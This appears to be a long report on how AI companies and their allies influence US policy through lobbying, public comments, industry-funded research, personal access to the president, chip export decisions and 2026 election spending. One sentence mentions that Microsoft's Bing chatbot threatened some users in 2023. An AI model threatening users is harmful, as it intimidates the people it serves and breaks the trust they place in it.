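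If Hall and Deardorff are right, researchers who look only for changed votes will miss much of what lobbying does. Its effects would appear before the vote, in the bills legislators draft, the amendments they prepare and the questions they ask at hearings. The company in the example would still have influence as defined earlier, because the bill might have failed without its help.

The theory applies equally to advocacy groups. In California, an organisation that sponsors a bill often helps write it and finds witnesses to support it, as safety groups did for SB 1047. A legislator whose allies have little money gets less of this help. Congress may therefore neglect problems that no well-funded group wants to solve, even if no legislator changes position.

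In *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994), David Austen-Smith and John Wright argued instead that lobbying can change minds, and that groups lobby friendly legislators mainly to stop opponents from winning them over. Federal disclosure reports cannot show which explanation fits AI companies, because they do not name the legislators each company met.

### Lobbying as access

Another theory is that political money buys access, meaning the chance to make a case to someone with power. This is hard to test with ordinary records, because legislators may meet donors who already share their views. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem by running an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016).

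A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. All the members who would attend had donated to political campaigns. The organisation described them as local campaign donors in a randomly chosen third of the requests, and as local constituents, with no mention of donations, in the rest.

Offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 2.4% of the time when they expected ordinary constituents and 12.5% of the time when they expected donors. Including meetings with other senior staff raises the figures to 5.5% and 18.8%. Because the organisation chose at random which offices learned about the donations, existing friendships or shared opinions are unlikely to explain the difference.

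The experiment is strong evidence that being known as a donor helps people get meetings. However, the largest difference is based on small numbers, about eight offices in one group and three in the other. The organisation also approached offices about only one bill, and Kalla and Broockman did not measure whether the meetings changed anything the legislators did. The attendees were local donors, not professional lobbyists or technology executives. An AI company may get meetings without donating, because officials want to know what its next model can do.

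The two theories are compatible. Donations may help a lobbyist get the first meeting, and useful work may lead to the next one. Useful work could matter more for AI safety policy, since few congressional offices have staff who can judge a technical claim about a frontier model.

### Information capture

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how companies can gain influence through information alone. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it must usually invite public comments and consider them, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important point. The law sets no limit on how much anyone can submit, so a company can send thousands of pages of technical material, all of which the agency has to read.

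Wagner used the term "information capture" for companies gaining control of an agency's decision through the material they submit. Groups with less money cannot afford to check this material, so they drop out. The agency is left to work out the details with the companies, and may soften the rule to avoid a lawsuit. This can happen even if every document is accurate and nobody hides anything.

Researchers disagree about how much public comments change agency rules (Tran and colleagues summarise the evidence). Several studies by Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, had more influence than others on final rules. In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules, however, Alexander Love found that agencies left the binding text unchanged for about two-thirds of the comments they cited. Love argues that agencies often cite comments to protect themselves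 in court.

### What 2,664 comments on AI contained

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in comments on federal AI policy. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, and chose 40 dockets (public files for proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. They included only dockets that dealt closely with AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

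The search produced 13,698 comments. The researchers removed duplicates from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. That left 2,664 comments, and a language model extracted the citations from them. To check the model, the researchers marked the citations in 101 documents by hand. It found between 81% and 90% of them, depending on the type of citation, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct.

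The study sorted commenters into six groups and compared how many sources they cited. The statistical model adjusted for comment length, for organisations that commented many times, and for dockets that invited more evidence than others.

| Type of commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
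| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Business | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal case.

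The researchers also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. They found no reliable difference between the groups, although they had expected companies to do this more than others, as a study of the food industry had found. Just over half of the commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

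When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the articles were preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 39% when universities cited theirs. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the study treats it as a question for further research. Preprints are common in AI research and made up 42% of all the research articles commenters cited.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the data offer little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Companies cited less technical evidence than every group except individuals, whereas one would expect them to cite the most if they were trying to overwhelm agencies with it. The researchers also note that this is inconsistent with the industry's frequent calls for "evidence-based" policy.

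The conclusion is reasonable but narrow. The study did not examine what each citation was for or whether any comment changed a policy. The business group includes companies of every kind, so the average could hide unusual behaviour by a few frontier developers. Adjusting for length also removes part of what worried Wagner, because a company that overwhelms an agency does so partly by writing more.

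The study's treatment of websites could also make businesses appear to supply less technical information of their own than they do. Frontier developers publish many of their safety test results on their own sites. The study would count these pages in the same category as news stories, and it detects self-citation less reliably for websites than for research articles.

### Industry ties in AI research

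A technology company's research can reach an agency through comments submitted by others. A university could cite a paper that the company paid for or helped to write, and the comment study would record it as a university citing research. The independence of comments therefore depends partly on the independence of the research they cite.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect evidence that academic AI research is hard to separate from industry. They note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also cite *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that most of the computer science professors it examined had worked for or received money from a large technology company.

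*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) omitted ties between five of its 17 authors and for-profit companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse. Its website later included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not identify those affiliations.

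Casper and colleagues think that demands for more evidence can become a delaying tactic, as they did when tobacco and fossil fuel companies faced regulation. AI companies also control some of the evidence, so a government that waits for proof of danger may be waiting for information that only they have. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

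These ties gave companies the opportunity to influence research, but they don't prove that companies distorted it. Companies employ many of the best AI researchers and own much of the computing power, so they would publish a great deal even if they had no interest in policy. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because tobacco companies denied the dangers of their product, whereas the leaders of several AI companies have publicly warned that theirs could be catastrophic. Casper and colleagues themselves say that the people who call for evidence-based policy are a diverse group.

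### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use even genuine safety work to resist oversight. In one of the two ways they describe, a company uses a protective technology to place its activities outside an existing law. For example, it might train a model on synthetic data, which software generates to imitate real records, and then argue that privacy law does not apply.

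In the second, a company uses its safety practices to change what regulators ask for. Suppose a developer designs a test for dangerous capabilities, runs it on its own model and publishes a good result. Officials may then discuss how to improve the test instead of whether an outsider should run it, or whether the law should allow the release of a model that fails it. The discussion then moves towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

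If a company influences policy by deciding what counts as a safety test, that influence would be hard to detect in lobbying reports or citation counts. Yew and Judge analyze technologies and laws to show how this could happen, but they do not measure how often officials dropped or weakened a rule as a result. The same test can also make a model safer, so its usefulness to the company does not prove that the company designed it to avoid regulation.

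Voluntary practices can also lead to binding rules. Several developers had published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow them. Governments can more easily require a practice that already exists, and companies find it harder to call that practice impossible. It would be a better sign of an anti-regulatory purpose if a company promoted its own safety tests but opposed any law that would let someone else check the results.

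### Where else can the government get expertise?

The usual reply to these concerns is that officials have to learn about AI from somebody. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that regulated companies are often best placed to produce the technical expertise regulators need. Only a developer has complete records of how it trained a model, what its internal tests found and what went wrong. Congress also reduced its own sources of advice in 1995, when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it independent reports on technical subjects since the 1970s.

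Officials who refused to talk to companies would probably write worse rules. They might require a test that does not work or set a deadline that engineers cannot meet. An agency that relies on companies for information can still make its own decisions if it can check that information.

Competition between companies gives officials some protection against one-sided advice. Nvidia and Anthropic want different export rules, so each has a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's argument. Competition doesn't help where the companies agree. Every developer would like to limit its legal liability and keep embarrassing test results private, so an official could consult all of them on those subjects and still hear only one side.

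Casper and colleagues propose that governments begin with laws that produce evidence by requiring developers to study and document the risks of their systems. Officials would then have a legal right to the information instead of depending on companies' goodwill. The government would still need people who can understand it, and AI companies can offer those people much higher salaries than it can.

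## Access to the president, appointments and chip exports

Some AI executives can influence policy without a lobbyist because the president takes their calls. Access means dealing directly with decision-makers outside the disclosed lobbying process, such as by phone, at a private dinner or on an advisory council. A chief executive who phones the president a few times a year spends too little time lobbying to count as a lobbyist, so the company does not have to list the executive in its lobbying reports.

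Federal bribery law makes it a crime to corruptly give an official something of value in return for an official act, and prosecutors must prove the link between the two. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a former Virginia governor who had accepted more than $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman and arranged meetings for him. The court held that setting up a meeting is not in itself an official act. A company can therefore give money to a president's favourite cause and later get a meeting without breaking the law, as long as nobody trades the gift for a decision.

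### A phone call in May 2026

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes an unusually clear case of access. The White House had invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on 21 May that would have set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The order's text ruled out any licensing requirement. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way.

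David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser two months earlier, had phoned the president that morning without telling White House staff. He warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American companies. Officials had thought he supported the order, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Semafor reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also helped persuade the White House, though Musk denied it.

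The draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review each model, but the order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30. Since both texts are known, the change is better evidence of influence than most lobbying produces. The evidence is still incomplete, because nobody has documented why the review period was shortened, and accounts of the call rest largely on anonymous officials. One of them said that Trump "just hates regulation" and so might have balked anyway.

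Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary review, so the people who stopped the order did not represent the whole industry. More than 60 Trump allies had unsuccessfully asked for mandatory testing a few days earlier.

### The revolving door and the law on conflicts of interest

The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the industries it oversees. People from AI companies bring knowledge that agencies lack, but they may also own shares in those companies, have friends there and hope for a future job in the industry.

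The main federal safeguard against conflicts of interest is a criminal law, section 208 of Title 18. It bars officials from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer. A particular matter can be a decision about one company or a rule for one industry, but not a broad policy such as tax reform. The law does not apply to the president or vice president.

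Suppose an official owns $1 million of shares in an AI start-up and the White House wants the official's help writing a rule on model testing. The official can sell the shares, stay out of the work or ask for a waiver. The person who appointed the official may grant the waiver after deciding that the shares are not substantial enough to be likely to affect the official's integrity.

A special government employee is a temporary official who may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365-day period and can keep an outside job. Section 208 still applies, but several other ethics rules are looser, and many of these employees file their financial disclosures confidentially.

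### David Sacks

Sacks, a co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures, hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024 that raised about $12 million. In January 2025 he became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reported that he and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (Michigan Public, 2025) reported from public documents that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

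The White House gave Sacks ethics waivers for both AI and cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covered matters "of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. The waiver let him work on rules for the whole industry even if they affected his investments.

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called these "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon granted in advance. She said they lacked the objective analysis that would protect the public. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the first waiver, which makes the approval less reassuring but does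 not prove that the office's review was wrong.

Sacks's holdings, his waivers and the policies he promoted are all documented. He argued for the December 2025 order against state AI laws, and Bose reported for Reuters that he presided over looser limits on chip sales to China. The claim that his investments changed his advice is an inference. A venture capitalist with no AI holdings might well have recommended the same policies, and Trump may have chosen Sacks because they already agreed. Even Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who lobbied against Sacks's policies, said his bigger problem was with Sacks's judgement.

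Democrats in Congress also questioned how long Sacks was staying. In September 2025, eight lawmakers opened an inquiry into whether he had exceeded his 130-day limit (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). He stepped down on 26 March 2026, fourteen months after he started, saying that he had reached the limit. The limit counts days worked, and an official cited in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) said that Sacks's days were not consecutive. Outsiders cannot check the total without a record of which days he worked.

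Sacks remains co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He held only that advisory role when he made the May phone call. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. On 4 October, Trump gave the title of AI czar to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

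### Other officials and company hires

Sriram Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. He left in June 2026 to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Zuckerberg sits on the advisory council that Kratsios and Sacks lead.

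Companies hire from government too. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that Meta recruited a former Trump adviser as its president and promoted a former administration official to general counsel, and that OpenAI hired another former Trump adviser to run its global energy policy. Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration include Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on chip controls at the National Security Council.

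If Krishnan's old job could have shaped his advice, the prospect of a job at Anthropic could also have shaped Kelly's or Chhabra's. There is no public evidence that it did, and in each case shared beliefs could explain both the policy work and the job.

### Congressional fellows paid for by donors

Critics of the safety movement make a similar complaint about Congress. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had been an early investor in Anthropic. The critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that licensing, which some safety advocates favoured,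 would protect the leading developers from competition.

Horizon responded that fellows work for the offices that host them and that it does not direct their advice. Congress allows outside organisations to pay for fellows, and many offices rely on these fellows for technical knowledge.

Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also supporting AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Such companies usually have a more direct financial interest in AI law than charitable donors do, but either kind of funder can decide which subjects an overworked office has time for. The fellows provide the free labour that Hall and Deardorff described, and their work can matter even if they are scrupulously neutral.

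The payments and placements are documented, but nobody has shown that a fellow from either programme changed the text of a bill. Congress never passed the licensing system that critics feared. A fellow also has much less power than a White House adviser, who can take part in the president's decisions.

### Gifts to the president's causes

Inaugural committees may accept donations of any size, including from corporations, which cannot give directly to federal candidates. Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million for Trump's January 2025 inauguration, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally gave the same amount.

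Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft later pledged money for a new White House ballroom. The donors give through a nonprofit, and most of the amounts are not public. Alphabet's is known because it came from a legal settlement, in which its subsidiary YouTube paid $24.5 million in 2025 to resolve Trump's claim over the suspension of his account. Of that, $22 million was for the ballroom.

Greg and Anna Brockman made the largest known gift, $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. They gave separately to Leading the Future.

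These gifts may buy goodwill, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors find it easier to get meetings. But the gifts are a poor predictor of policy, partly because so many rivals gave. OpenAI supported the May 2026 order, but the $25 million that OpenAI's president gave did not save it. The government restricted Nvidia's main product for China less than three months after the company gave to the inauguration. A company might also give because it fears being the only one that didn't, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic gave companies some reason for that fear. Such a gift would be evidence of the president's power over the company.

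### Why chip exports are a safety question

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. Export controls on these chips limit how many advanced models a rival country can train and run, including models for cyberattacks or weapons. Some safety advocates also think a secure American lead would give developers time to be careful. Opponents say the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which the United States could not control.

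Chip exports are the best test of access in AI policy, because the policy changed several times and one company had an enormous stake in it. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the sales Nvidia lost to the controls at about $50 billion. There are three main explanations for what Trump did:

- **Company influence:** Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, talked him into it.
- **Trade bargaining:** Trump used chips to get concessions from China.
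- **Dependence:** officials believed that selling China somewhat older chips would keep its developers reliant on American technology.

### The H20, April to August 2025

The Biden administration restricted advanced chip exports in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. One limit is a score that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. At the time, chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence:

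H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H20 scored about half the limit, though its fast memory made it good at running trained models. The H200 scored more than three times the limit.

In early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club where seats reportedly cost $1 million. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 chip. Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it that same day that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. If the dinner helped Nvidia at all, the benefit lasted less than a week. The new restriction fits better with trade bargaining than with Huang's access to Trump, who was in the middle of a tariff war with China.

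Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The timing supports the influence explanation, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered the other two. He connected the decision to a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets, and he said that Chinese developers should get hooked on American technology. All three explanations fit the events and may be partly true. Huang was the best-known advocate of the dependence argument, so he could have succeeded by persuading officials that it was right.

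In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. By Trump's account, a private conversation with one executive changed the terms of a national security decision and saved Nvidia $50 million on every $1 billion of sales. The 20% may have been only an opening bid, so the conversation's effect could be smaller.

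The deal fits the dependence argument less well, because charging for exports discourages the sales that are supposed to create dependence. The deal also gave the government a financial reason to approve licences. Lawyers questioned whether it was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licence applications.

Nvidia had used its access in Washington to win permission to sell the H20 in China, but China then discouraged its companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

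### The H200 and Congress

On 8 December 2025, five days after another meeting with Huang, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Sales of Nvidia's newest chips to China remained banned. In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the change into its rules, with case-by-case review and a cap tied to sales in the United States.

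*Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), an opinion column in BusinessWorld, argued that technology companies' influence explained the chip sales. That same week, the administration had cited competition with China as a reason to override state AI laws. The column argued that this was hard to reconcile with selling China better chips unless both policies served technology companies. Supporters of the sales would answer that both policies are meant to spread American technology. China's rejection of the H20 had weakened that argument, although it could also mean that China would accept only a better chip.

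Trade bargaining is a plausible explanation here too, because Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed a truce in October. However, neither government announced a Chinese concession in return for H200 exports. Of the chip decisions, this one most strongly supports the influence explanation, though the evidence is still mostly the decision's timing and who benefited from it.

Members of both parties tried to tighten the controls. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate included the measure in its 2025 defence bill, but negotiators removed it in December after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. On 4 December, the day after Huang's meeting with Trump, senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would block sales of stronger chips for 30 months. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to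 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip sales as it reviews arms sales.

Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of chips, reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, so its fate was not simply a victory of industry over government. Nvidia had an ally in the White House and needed only to keep one provision out of a large bill.

### Huang's return and the Senate hearing

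In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore-based company Megaspeed who allegedly has ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, he later testified that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. The testimony is direct evidence of a close relationship between the company and the White House, but it does not show why Trump approved the chip sales a year earlier.

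The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December about whether chips sold to Megaspeed and others had ended up in China. He acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports. In May 2025, while Congress was considering tighter controls, he had said there was no evidence of chip diversion. If Nvidia had evidence then, its denial would be a form of information capture. Senator Warren accused Huang of lying, but no one has proven what he knew in 2025.

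In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the committee he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He also denied giving Alice Huang confidential information, and repeated his view that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. In a private interview with House investigators two days earlier, he had said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

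Senators of both parties were hostile. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve its records. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Lutnick's department issues the export licences, so he may be able to explain what Huang asked for and what the administration expected from China in return.

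## Election spending by AI interests

Election spending can change who holds office or make officials afraid of losing it, while lobbyists and well-connected executives try to persuade people already in office. White (2026) reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that political committees focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Some of these committees want lighter rules for AI developers and others want stricter ones, and the two sides spent against each other in the most expensive of these races.

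### What each kind of group discloses

Federal law bars corporations from giving to candidates and limits individual gifts to a few thousand dollars per election. Neither rule applies to donations to a super PAC, because it buys its own advertisements instead of giving the candidate money. A super PAC must report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and must report large purchases of campaign advertising within 48 hours, or 24 hours in the last weeks before an election.

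Super PACs report their donors less often than their advertising, so their spending can become public before their donors do. Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Building the Future, a super PAC that favours data centres, reported no donations up to 30 September 2026 and then spent $400,000 on South Carolina's Senate race.

Nonprofit advocacy groups generally don't have to name their donors. They can run "issue ads", which praise or criticise a politician without telling people how to vote. They can also give to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as the donor. This is a common route for dark money. Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, includes both super PACs and a nonprofit. NOTUS reported that in 2025 its main super PAC gave $5 million each to a super PAC for Democratic races (Think Big), a super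 PAC for Republican races (American Mission) and a nonprofit (Build American AI).

Shell companies can hide where a super PAC's money ends up. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed an FEC complaint against Think Big and American Mission on 5 May 2026, according to its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). Think Big had paid 96.8% of its money, over $6.4 million, to a new company, Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to another new company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

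By late October the sum exceeded $30 million, according to figures from The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

A committee is allowed to hire a contractor that hires others. The complaint alleges that these two companies did no real work of their own, and that the committees should therefore have named the firms that made and placed the advertisements. The Campaign Legal Center suggests that those firms may have wanted to avoid publicity, or feared that clients in one party would drop them for working with a network that helps both. The allegation concerns who received the money; the super PACs did disclose their donors.

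### The Fairshake strategy

Leading the Future's founders borrowed their approach from Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors. Duong (2026) calls the two networks "intertwined" because both received large donations from Andreessen Horowitz and its executives. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two chief strategists, had also advised Fairshake.

In early 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost the primary for a California Senate seat. Crypto groups then spent $40 million on the Ohio race in which Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, lost his seat. Fairshake took credit at once, and Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In July 2025 Congress passed the first major crypto law, on digital coins tied to the dollar,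 with votes from both parties.

The attack is partly meant for politicians in other races, who may avoid the subject if they see an opponent of the industry lose an expensive campaign. The advertisements can be about immigration or health care instead of crypto or AI, because other politicians learn from the news who paid for the campaign and why.

A legislator who is thinking of sponsoring an AI safety bill could estimate the danger this way:

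Expected cost = chance of being attacked × loss in the chance of winning if attacked

Suppose the bill is popular and sponsoring it would raise the legislator's chance of re-election by 2 percentage points. If the legislator sees a 5% chance of an attack that would cost 10 points, the expected cost is half a point, and sponsoring the bill is worthwhile. Now suppose the industry defeats another sponsor. The legislator revises the chance of an attack to 40% and the damage to 15 points:

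40% × 15 points = 6 points

The bill now costs more than it gains, and the legislator drops it. The industry has spent nothing in the legislator's own district.

This strategy works only if the first target loses and other politicians believe both that the money was the reason and that the group can afford to do it again. If an opposing group promises to defend sponsors and cuts the damage from 15 points to 4, the expected damage falls to 1.6 points and sponsoring the bill becomes worthwhile again, as it would if the bill were more popular.

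The threat is also weaker when many legislators support a bill, so the strategy works best against the first few to take up an issue. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against its main target and ended the elections with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns of that size. If 50 legislators sponsored a bill together, each would face about a 4% chance of being one of the two targets.

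### Groups that want lighter rules

Fortune (2025) reported that the political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million promised for candidates friendly to AI. Its main aim is a single national framework in place of separate state laws. The largest donors are Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman. The investor Ron Conway and a company owned by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis firm Palantir, gave smaller sums. According to Hashim and Irwin, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped found the network. OpenAI was not among the reported donors.

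Meta set up its own committees and concentrated on elections in the states, whose legislatures write most of the binding rules on AI. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million. Its committees include the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes the company's activity in California and Texas. White's $79 million figure covers only federal races, so it excludes Meta's spending on state elections.

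Innovation Council Action is a newer group that also wants national rules to override state ones, according to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

### Groups that want stricter rules

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Like its rival, Public First has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democratic races and Defending Our Values for Republican ones. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that such generic names hide the groups' connection to AI, a criticism that applies equally to Leading the Future's super PACs, Think Big and American Mission.

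Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the first gift, the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and that vast sums had gone to groups opposed to regulation (WYSU, 2026). Stan wrote in early July that Anthropic had restricted its money to policy education. In October, after the second gift, Sledge (2026) described the restriction in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* as a ban on using the money for elections. Sledge separately lists a personal gift of $1 million to the network from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

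The condition limits the use of Anthropic's money, but it may not reduce what the network can spend on campaigns. Suppose Public First wants to spend $20 million on education and $20 million on elections, and has raised $20 million from other donors. Without Anthropic's money, it can't fully fund both. If Anthropic gives $20 million for education, Public First can spend all of the other donors' money on elections.

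Several smaller groups joined this side during 2026:

- **Guardrails Alliance**, which has union backing, had spent $1.2 million against candidates supported by Leading the Future by mid-October.
- **You Can Push Back** gets its money from Chris Larsen, the co-founder of Ripple, and concentrates on AI regulation.
- **Tomorrow Together** announced $4 million in spending three weeks before the election.

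### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put the AI industry's election money at anywhere from $50 million to $250 million. Most of these figures are accurate but measure different things.

Leading the Future announced $125 million for its first year, a total that included promises, but its filings showed $50.8 million in actual donations by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Nearly all of that came from the Brockmans ($25 million), Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million), Conway ($500,000) and Lonsdale's company ($250,000).

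Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network announced a total of more than $140 million in April 2026. Its main super PAC had raised another $25 million in the first quarter, which brings the documented donations to about $76 million. That leaves a gap of $64 million. A second $25 million gift that the Brockmans had promised but never made probably explains part of it. The rest could be other pledges or donations to the nonprofit, whose donors are not public.

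Transfers within a network can also inflate a total. Leading the Future's main super PAC passed another $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding up the receipts of all three committees counts that $20 million twice. The $30 million that went to the Delaware companies is already part of the network's spending, so adding it to that spending would count it twice as well.

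Totals for "AI money" combine both sides. According to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026), AI committees of every kind had raised $107 million by August. Hashim and Irwin put campaign spending by Leading the Future, the industry's main network, at $28.4 million by mid-October. It spent about $10 million on the general election, some of it before that date, so its total was no more than $38.4 million. That is just under half of the $79 million in AI money spent on federal races, so other groups spent the majority. The $250 million figure is larger because it includes $170.5 million from crypto groups.

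### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. When he ran for Congress in a heavily Democratic part of Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* describes a suspicion that Leading the Future wanted to make him an "early and brutal example".

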